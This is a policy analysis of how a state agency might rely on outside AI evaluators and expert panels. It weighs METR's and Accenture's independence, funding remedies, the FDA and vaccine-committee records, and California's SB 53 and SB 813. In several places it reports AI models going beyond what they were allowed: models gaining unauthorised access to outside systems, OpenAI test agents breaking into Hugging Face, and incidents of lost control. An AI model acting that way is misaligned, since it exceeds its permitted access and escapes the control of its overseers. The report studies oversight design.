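Gyges is right about staffing if the comparison is with bank supervision. METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, who have to cover several developers, and its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. That may be enough to answer one question about research speed, but not to supervise a company.

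The charge about authority is the strongest. When Anthropic asked METR to investigate its models' unauthorised access to outside systems, the initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and METR needed Anthropic's consent to extend it. A bank can't end its supervisor's oversight in this way. METR doesn't claim to provide that kind of oversight, so on this point Gyges disagrees more with Amodei than with METR.

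METR's general answer to worries about its independence is its conflict of interest policy, in which it calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority" and promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It can also point to the criticism it has repeatedly published of Anthropic's risk reports.

That record is encouraging but ambiguous. In its reviews of May, October and November 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or reasoning but accepted the company's overall risk rating each time. An honest evaluator would do that if the ratings were right, and so would one that felt free to challenge Anthropic's arguments but not its conclusions. METR's statement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold is better evidence of independence, because the company was less likely to welcome it.

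Friendships and free access would tend to make METR too kind to Anthropic. That is a reason for the agency to be more careful with METR's reassurances about the company, but not with its warnings, which METR gave in spite of those ties.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also brought in as an evaluator, has a more conventional conflict of interest because it makes money by helping other companies use Claude, Anthropic's model.

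In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The companies also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design new products. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the partnership, which now includes evaluation. If Accenture reported that Claude was too dangerous for hospitals, it would damage its own sales.

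This could matter even though Accenture is big. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Enron's fees were also less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who worked on Enron's account needed it far more than the firm as a whole did. The same could be true of the managers who run Accenture's Claude business.

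Accenture also has interests that conflict with Anthropic's. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), from an analyst firm, notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI only days before the one with Anthropic. In May 2026, Anthropic also launched a services company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm. Fortune (2026) reported that the new company had about $1.5 billion in committed capital and would compete directly with the largest consulting firms. Accenture is therefore a partner of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a competitor of Anthropic's new company. The agency can't assume that these interests cancel out, and it would struggle to tell which one had influenced a given sentence in a report.

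Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture could survive without Anthropic, but it has too much at stake to meet the spirit of that rule. It could still do useful work on narrow factual questions, such as whether a safeguard was running on a given date, if someone else can check the answers. The agency shouldn't rely on Accenture alone to judge whether Claude is safe. It should also ask whether Accenture's evaluators report to anyone who sells Claude, and whether their bonuses depend on the partnership.

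### Comparing the remedies

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different way for a developer to reward or punish an evaluator.

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on developers | Evaluators having to win each developer's business | Pressure from whoever controls the budget |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Dependence on one funder | Contributors who share an interest, or leave together |
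| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Side payments and later jobs |
| Ban on owning shares | Direct gains from a favourable report | Friendships, careers and donors' shares |
| Cooling-off period | Job offers as a reward | Existing friendships, and harder recruitment |
| Protection from dismissal | Threats to end an awkward assessment | Uncooperative developers, and poor evaluators who stay too long |

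A levy is better than a voluntary fund if the legislature can impose one, because a developer can't stop paying it after a bad report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, used compulsory fees on listed companies to fund a new body that oversees their auditors. A levy of $10 million a year on each of six frontier developers would raise $60 million, which those companies could easily afford. The government would control the money from a levy, so an evaluator that might have to criticise the government would need a budget fixed for several years.

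Paying evaluators from a levy achieves much less if developers can still choose them. Assigning evaluators to developers would address that, but similar proposals have fared poorly in politics. Three former heads of America's financial markets regulator, the SEC, supported forcing listed companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left this out of Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2010, the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex investments such as CDOs. The final law required only a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

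Because there are so few AI evaluators, a regulator could use a milder version. It could list three groups qualified for a given test, let the developer object to one, and appoint one of the other two for two or three years. The developer would keep some protection against an evaluator it had good reason to distrust, but it couldn't keep switching evaluators until one passed its model.

A ban on owning shares in AI developers is easy to adopt and should apply to everyone who works on an assessment, and to their partners. Cooling-off periods are harder to get right. Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year. A similar rule for AI could stop an evaluator's staff from taking a job at a developer within a year of assessing it. But the best candidates could often earn more by going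 straight to a developer, and this rule might persuade them to do so. Evaluators would probably have to pay former staff during the waiting period. A rule that kept new staff from assessing their former employer for a year or two would do less harm to recruitment.

Making dismissals public can be a first step in protecting evaluators from them. A company listed in the United States must announce within four business days that it has dismissed its auditor. It must also disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor, who states publicly whether it accepts the company's account. A state could require the same when a developer ends an evaluator's access or declines to renew an agreement. This would cost very little and make it harder to remove a good evaluator quietly, and developers could still replace a bad one.

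If the agency can make only a few changes, it should choose the evaluator itself, pay for the hospital test from a levy, and have another team repeat a random sample of the tests. These changes are similar to those that worked in Gujarat. The agency would still need a law requiring developers to hand over their models before release, because an evaluator that relies on a developer's permission has a reason to keep the developer happy, whoever pays its salaries.

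## Learning from the record of expert advisory panels

AI evaluators are too new for anyone to know what happens when officials rely on them for decades. Expert panels in medicine have a much longer record, and the officials who use them face much the same problem as the state agency.

### How a panel works

The body that wants advice usually writes the question the panel answers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to consult an advisory committee about a new drug and how to word the question it votes on. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the wording varied a lot even when the FDA was making the same kind of decision. Some committees voted on whether a drug should be approved, and others on whether approval should be delayed.

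Somebody then has to choose the members. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026), appointing its members used to take about two years and involved outreach to professional organisations, letters of recommendation and a steering committee review. The FDA has more flexibility to adjust its panels. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the 1,315 participants at 88 meetings were temporary members.

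Panel members rarely start from raw data. At ACIP, working groups review the evidence and draft proposals, which the full committee debates in public. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) lists what the committee has to weigh, including benefits, harms, values, cost, fairness and feasibility, so the committee's recommendations are judgments rather than scientific findings.

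FDA committees record dissent by voting and then asking members to explain their votes. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* raises the concern that a yes-or-no vote can hide a member's uncertainty. An official who hears only that "the committee recommended approval" also can't tell a vote of 15 to 0 from one of 8 to 7, so the explanations are worth reading.

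Finally, advice has an effect only if the recipient acts on it. The FDA is free to ignore its committees. ACIP's role is also formally advisory, but once the CDC adopts one of its recommendations, federal law requires insurers to cover the vaccine. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children from poor families.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

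Daval and colleagues looked at all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and were able to compare 298 votes with what the FDA did afterwards. By November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of these votes (88%) and against the other 36. In 26 of those 36 cases it was more permissive than its advisers, usually because it approved a new drug that they had voted against.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) seems to contradict this. It covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and reports that the FDA disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time. The FDA was stricter than its advisers in three quarters of those disagreements.

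Much of the contradiction probably comes from when the researchers stopped counting. Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs look very different after one year than they do at the end of the study:

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

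The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced. After a year, the FDA looked strict because it had still not approved 22 drugs that its advisers supported and had approved only eight that they opposed. It later approved most of the 22, along with more of the drugs they had opposed. For drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote.

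New evidence may well have appeared in those 700 days, so a late approval doesn't always mean the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency rarely asked them to reconsider. Only eight meetings in twelve years returned to a question that a committee had already voted on. In six of them, the committee changed its vote from no to yes.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

The FDA and its advisers would sometimes agree by chance. Of the 207 votes on new drugs that Daval and colleagues tracked to the end, 71% were in favour, and the FDA eventually approved 78% of the drugs. If it had ignored the votes and approved the same share at random, it would still have matched its advisers about 62% of the time.

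The real figure of 88% is well above that, but the FDA and its committees look at the same trials. If each independently reached the right answer 94% of the time, they would agree in 89% of cases without either listening to the other.

The FDA also chooses when to consult its committees. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. If an agency consults its advisers mainly when it expects their support, it will rarely have to overrule them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, suggests that the FDA uses committees partly to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals.

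A panel's membership can matter as much as its timing. In 2023, because of safety concerns, the FDA restricted four peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for wounds and weight loss. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favours them. A committee met in July 2026 to reconsider the restrictions. Before the meeting, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported that some of its members promoted such products, and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that a narrow majority then voted to let pharmacies make all four, despite little evidence that they are safe or work. If the FDA lifts the restrictions, a study like Daval's would count that as agreement between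 the agency and its advisers.

An agency can check whether advice influences it by writing down its provisional decision before reading the advice, then later counting how often it changed its mind. The state agency could do this with its evaluator for almost no extra work. If the advice never changes a decision, the agency is getting only reassurance from it, and if the agency always switches to the evaluator's answer, it is deferring completely, perhaps without having decided to.

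### What happened to the vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, and two days later he appointed the first replacements. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, said he was putting "the restoration of public trust" above any pro- or anti-vaccine agenda (Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* gives the full statement). Over the next six months the new committee voted against a preservative in some flu vaccines and weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for giving newborns a hepatitis B vaccine. In January 2026, without waiting for the committee, the CDC stopped recommending four more vaccines for all children. Together with the earlier changes, this reduced the number of routine childhood vaccines from 13 to seven.

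The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March, US District Judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts, the committee's votes and the appointments of 13 members. Federal law requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of views, and Murphy found that only six of ACIP's 15 members at the time seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The ruling is preliminary. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that, at an appeal hearing in October, the government challenged only the block on appointments, and some judges doubted that Murphy had justified it properly. The committee had not met since the ruling and still had no working membership in November.

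States had been able to follow ACIP, an outside group, without thinking much about it. *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026), which counts Washington, D.C. as a state, reports that 22 states had stopped following federal advice on at least some childhood vaccines by September 2025, and 28 had by January 2026. Most of the 28 had turned to the American Academy of Pediatrics. KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* puts the August figure at 30 states plus D.C.

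Party explains which states left better than any assessment of the new members' expertise does. By January, every state with a Democratic governor had left except Virginia, whose governor had taken office that week, while only four states with Republican governors had left. Some states probably did check the new members' qualifications and find them inadequate, but many on both sides were probably deferring to their politicians' view of the panel.

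Medical societies that had worked closely with ACIP for decades also lost trust in it. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists withdrew from the committee, according to CIDRAP's *The State of U.S. Vaccine Policy*, and several societies now publish their own recommendations. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid" and said the societies lack the resources to replace a working committee.

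### Laws that name a panel

A state can announce that it no longer trusts the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) and still have laws that require people to follow it. Baker-White (2025), in *States Seek Policy Guidance Beyond ACIP Vaccine Recommendations*, found references to the committee's recommendations in the laws or regulations of nearly every state. Legislators wrote them when ACIP was a slow, carefully chosen body of vaccine experts. Because the laws named the committee without specifying the qualities that made it worth following, they still applied after the committee lost those qualities. Alabama's law, quoted in ASTHO's *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law*, refers to "the most recent version" of the committee's advice, regardless of who wrote it. In seven states, pharmacists' authority to give COVID-19 vaccines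 depended directly on ACIP, so patients there might suddenly need a doctor's prescription (Kansas Health Institute's *How Shifts in Federal Vaccine Policy Shape State Decision-Making*).

Some legislatures have rewritten these laws. California amended more than 25 statutes to use its own health department's advice, ACIP's advice as it stood on 1 January 2025, or both. Maryland did something similar for insurance. Colorado's board of health must now consider recommendations from ACIP and four medical societies when it decides which vaccines schools require.

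Keeping old advice in place works acceptably for vaccines because the measles vaccine of 2025 is still good. It would work poorly for AI because the state agency would learn very little about the models of late 2026 from a hospital test designed in January 2025.

Naming a panel in law does make it harder for an agency to bypass. Murphy blocked the January cuts partly because Congress had named ACIP in several statutes, so the CDC couldn't simply go around it. But being named didn't keep the committee's members from being replaced. A state that wants to guard against both could specify how members of the panel it follows must be chosen and what they must know. It could also make its deference lapse if, say, more than half of the members change within a year, until the legislature votes to renew it.

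### The main AI panels

The European Union's panel has the most formal power. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They advise the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. Their advice covers matters such as how to evaluate a model and whether it belongs in the category with the strictest duties.

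The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* lets the panel prepare an alert on its own initiative, but a majority of all members must support it, or at least 31 if all 60 seats are full. The European Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. If panel members need a developer's confidential information for their work, a third of the panel must back the request, and the AI Office can still refuse it.

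The Commission chooses the members, so it has some of the influence that Kennedy had over ACIP, but the regulation gives it much less freedom. Members serve two-year terms, and the Commission may dismiss them if they break the rules on independence or confidentiality. Replacements normally come from a reserve list of qualified applicants. The Commission could not appoint a completely different panel until 2028. Members must publish declarations of interest, and they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* notes that the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models.

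The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a broader audience. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess existing research, and its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) highlights the panel's warning that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

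In September the panel published a brief on how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, attributes the break-in to neglected basic cybersecurity and describes a more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it reviews safeguards from other industries, and a panel member argues in the release that people need to adapt them for AI. That is close to a recommendation, but a government that disagreed with it couldn't dismiss the whole brief as political, because the findings about what happened are separate.

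Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that even the panel's definition of AI is political. In his view, the July report tries to sound neutral by describing AI systems without mentioning the people who design and train them, which makes it easier for policymakers to overlook those people's responsibility. His complaint about the wording is reasonable, although he acknowledges that elsewhere the report names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of developing countries, warns that such a panel must be free of political influence to be credible but close enough to governments to be useful.

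The International AI Safety Report is older than either panel. It grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 experts contribute to it. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. The second full edition came out in February 2026. It summarises evidence about what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, and deliberately recommends no policies.

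| | Who chooses the experts | May it recommend policy? | What must governments do in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission, after an open call | Yes, on how to apply the AI Act | Nothing automatic, but an alert lets the Commission investigate |
| UN panel | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | No | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and organisers, with an advisory panel that governments nominate | No | Nothing |

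A summary without recommendations is useful to readers whose goals differ from the experts', because they can apply their own risk thresholds. It is less useful to the state agency, which needs to know whether forty hours of testing are enough. None of these panels will answer that question unless asked, and only the EU panel has the job of advising on such questions.

If the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the EU panel all reach the same conclusion, a legislator shouldn't treat them as three independent opinions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU panel. Brundage and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, are also on the EU panel.

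### California's expert report and SB 53

California is an example of outside advice turning into law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required frontier developers to adopt safety plans and hire auditors, and exposed them to lawsuits over failures. Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and finished the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

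The working group didn't endorse any bill, but it recommended principles, which the UN panel is not allowed to do. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was still before the legislature, and in July he added much of the report's substance to it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

| What the report favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Public information about developers' safety practices and tests | Makes large developers publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers publish a report on each new model |
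| Reports to government when something goes wrong | Requires reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors |
| Outside assessment, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith | Makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but requires no outside testing and gives researchers no such protection |
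| Thresholds that combine several measures and can change | Uses computing power and, for the strictest duties, revenue above $500 million, and has a state department review the definitions every year |

The match is close, but as with the FDA, that doesn't show how much difference the advice made. SB 53 protected whistleblowers before the working group had published even a draft. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so Wiener had little need for experts to suggest them. The best evidence of influence is the timing of the July amendments, which added public frameworks and incident reporting to a bill that lacked them. The act's opening findings also credit the working group.

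The report probably mattered mainly because of who asked for it and who wrote it. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, SB 1047, and would have found it awkward to reject one built on advice from his own experts. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI company. By Calvert's argument, support for new rules from someone with that record should have persuaded sceptical legislators more than support from a longtime campaigner.

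Outside assessment fared worst. The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Californians can now read what a large developer promises to do about safety, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it keeps those promises.

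## Choosing how much authority to hand over

A legislature that decides to trust an outside group must also decide how much authority to give it. The legislature can ask the group for advice, let it publish its findings, give its verdict legal consequences, have it write the standard, or let it block a model. A difference between the group's goals and the legislature's usually does more harm as the group gains authority.

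The state agency's 2% threshold would make sense if restricting a safe model cost the state $10 million and allowing a dangerous one cost $490 million. Suppose the agency and its evaluator agree that a new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. By the agency's standards, the expected cost is $4.9 million if the model is allowed and $9.9 million if it is restricted. The evaluator, whose threshold is 0.5%, would restrict it. If the evaluator decides, the difference in goals costs the state an expected $5 million.

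### Advice

When a group only gives advice, the agency makes the decision and can ignore the group. If the evaluator honestly reports 1%, the agency can allow the AI model and lose nothing. But the evaluator may exaggerate, as in the earlier model, and the agency needs staff who understand the advice and are willing to act on it.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued for a version of this in September 2026. He thinks AI companies are moving so fast that the US government will soon only be able to let them carry on or shut them down. He wants the government to put outside evaluators in the companies. After an incident, they would find out what happened and what needs to change. Between incidents, a few of them would stay inside each company, reading internal messages and logs and questioning executives. They could alert an official with the power to intervene but would have hardly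 any power themselves.

Leicht prefers outsiders partly because the government lacks the expertise. Several departments are also competing for control of AI policy, and an outside evaluator can work for whichever one wins. Evaluators such as METR already know the companies' safety teams, who would probably stop talking if a government agent joined their chat. He also doesn't want officials placed inside private companies, a practice he associates with the Chinese Communist Party.

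Leicht's plan wouldn't need a new law at first. The White House would tell companies what it wanted, and he expects them to comply because they don't want to risk their stock market listings or their relations with the administration. He calls this way of governing objectionable and would prefer legislation, but doubts Congress will act in time.

The government would make every decision under this plan, so its goals would matter far more than the evaluators' goals. If the White House ignored a warning, the evaluators could do nothing more. Leicht accepts that people who distrust the administration will be less comfortable with his plan. The state agency would also gain nothing from the plan unless the evaluators could talk to states.

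Some policymakers worry about capture, in which evaluators come to serve the companies they oversee. Leicht replies that the problem is worse today, because companies can refuse to let evaluators in, and that evaluators could be tougher once the government required access. This is a good argument for a law but a weaker one for an informal request from the White House, since a company that admits evaluators to please an administration can send them away when the administration loses interest.

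### Published verification

A group has more influence if it publishes its conclusions, because the agency can publish a reply but can't overrule the report or control who else acts on it. If the evaluator calls the 1% model "unacceptable", some hospitals may refuse to buy it even though the agency allows it, and the state bears part of the $5 million cost. An auditor that checks only whether a developer did what it promised has less room to apply its own goals, but it will also pass a developer that promised very little.

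The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a weak version of this. It contained four commitments but no deadlines. Stan reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the companies set no deadlines for completing or publishing the auditors' work.

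The accord also doesn't define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or give the auditor such a narrow task that it never looked at the main risks. Desai is right about this gap, though her own company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

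State laws are binding, though most don't require an outside audit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 relies on government bodies to check what companies disclose, the approach named in the title of GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Large developers must file the incident reports within 72 hours, and a first violation of the act can cost up to $1 million.

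Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says no other state had required this.

| | Is it binding? | Does it require an outside audit? | When does it start? |
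|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Companies have promised to hire auditors | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

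The same few companies sell their models in every state, so an Illinois audit could help regulators elsewhere if they can see the report. But developers release new models much more often than once a year. A yearly audit can show whether a company runs its safety programme properly, but it will usually come too late to help the state agency decide whether hospitals should buy the newest model.

### Verification with legal consequences

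A group's verdict has more authority when it changes a company's legal position. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government could revoke a regulator's licence if it did a bad job.

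American states have taken up a version that relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government authorises to check AI developers against safety standards. Its main promoter is Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored California's bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the system Fathom describes in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the state sets goals, licensed verifiers turn them into technical criteria, and developers can volunteer to have their models checked. A model that passes gets a seal of approval, which it loses if it stops meeting the criteria.

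Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy oversight. Under Fathom's proposal it would be voluntary, so companies would need a reason to take part. A verification seal might attract customers, and Fathom suggests that states could also offer verified companies some protection from lawsuits.

That protection is central to Ball's (2025) *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers who opted in to private oversight would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models. Because joining is voluntary, the scheme has to offer developers something better than they have now. Ball, a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, so he wants several private bodies to try different approaches, with the government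 authorising and supervising them. They would examine whole companies, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

Legal protection can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. Suppose criminals might use a model to attack a hospital and do $500 million of damage. For $6 million, the developer could add a safeguard that lowers the chance of an attack by three percentage points, which would prevent $15 million of damage on average. If the hospital would have a 60% chance of winning its full losses in court, the safeguard saves the developer $9 million in expected damages, so it is worth buying. If a certificate cuts the hospital's chance of winning to 20%, the saving falls to $3 million, and the developer will add the safeguard only if the verifier requires it.

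The verifier's judgement then largely replaces the court's. That could be an improvement, because courts act only after someone has been hurt, and a good verifier knows more about AI than a jury does. But if the verifier cares less about hospitals than the legislature does, or overlooks the safeguard, the state loses an average of $9 million, which is the $15 million of extra damage minus the $6 million the developer saved.

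California considered giving certified developers strong legal protection, then dropped the idea. A 2025 version of the bill, included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given them a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If someone sued over an injury or damaged property, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. In the law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

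The final SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result, but it must be operationally independent of that company. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Unregistered auditors will then be unable to carry out audits that state law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

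Counts of the states with such laws differ. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) calls California the third, after Connecticut and Virginia. But Virginia's final act, the General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, only required a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026. One draft from the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had a state technology agency license verifiers.

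| | What the state had enacted by early December 2026 | What a verified company gains |
|---|---|---|
| California | A process for designating verifiers, with criteria due by January 2028 | Evidence that a court may consider |
| Connecticut | A pilot with up to five verifiers | Evidence to support its defence in private lawsuits |
| Virginia | A study | Nothing yet |

Two states have created a role for these organisations. Connecticut's pilot begins in July 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI. The University of Connecticut will evaluate it and recommend whether to make it permanent. Until that evaluation is done, there will be little evidence about how well licensed AI verifiers work.

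California may not wait for that evidence. Nine days after Newsom signed SB 813, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) announced an order to speed up both laws. Newsom also asked experts whether the state should make frontier developers host a verifier on their premises. In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the proposed Assure Act, which would put auditors inside the largest companies and extend the state's rules to more developers and to model development.

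### Writing the standard

A group that writes the standard decides what every developer must do. The government can reject the group's draft or change it later, but it no longer considers each case separately. Suppose the evaluator writes a test that fails any model with more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If twenty models a year have a 1% chance, the agency loses $100 million a year instead of $5 million.

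The agency can limit this loss by capping what the group may demand, as in the earlier example of a maximum number of testing hours. For technical details, the group's knowledge is often worth the remaining loss.

In American accounting, the SEC has legal power over the rules for listed companies, but since 1973 it has relied on a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, to write them. In 2009, after members of Congress threatened to step in, the board loosened its rules on how banks valued assets that hardly anyone was buying. Politicians could therefore overrule the experts when they disagreed strongly enough, which kept the standard under democratic control but also let banks lobby for a weaker one.

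Verifiers can end up with more of this power than legislators intended. In Fathom's model, the state sets only the goals, and each verifier writes its own criteria. Under SB 813, a group applying to be a verifier proposes the benchmarks and methods it will use, and the state decides whether to accept the group. Newsom's September order raised the possibility of going further, either by requiring developers' safety documents to meet standards that a verifier deemed adequate or by having outsiders write developers' safety plans for them.

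The resulting recommendations keep more power with the state. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises a report that Hadfield and three other experts advised on. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and that independent groups test models throughout training, development and deployment. Testing would be compulsory, as in Hadfield and Clark's original idea. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

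Industry could also write the standards itself, through an organisation like those that regulate American stockbrokers. Leicht thinks such a body could designate evaluators and tell them what to check. He reports that many observers expect it to be ineffective, partly because members who care less about safety would weaken its rules.

### Power to block

If a group has the power to block a model, its decision is final unless a court or another body can reverse it. Differences in goals can cost the state the most here, and a group that is too lenient can cost it more than one that is too strict. The evaluator's threshold of 0.5% is a quarter of the agency's. If the evaluator judges the risk correctly, it can cost the state at most $7.5 million on a single model, by blocking one with a risk just above 0.5%. A lenient group with a threshold of 8%, four times the agency's, could cost the state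 up to $30 million by allowing a model with a risk just below 8%.

A legislature that can't find a group with exactly its own goals might therefore prefer one that is too strict, but this depends on how risky the models are. If most of them have a risk between 0.5% and 2%, the strict group will constantly make small mistakes, while the lenient group may hardly ever make a large one.

The European Union gives private companies a power of this kind over medical devices. Before a manufacturer can sell a riskier device, it needs a certificate from a "notified body", which it chooses and pays. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer PIP was filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. PIP had a certificate from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it. Requiring private approval didn't protect patients from a certified manufacturer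 that used unapproved material.

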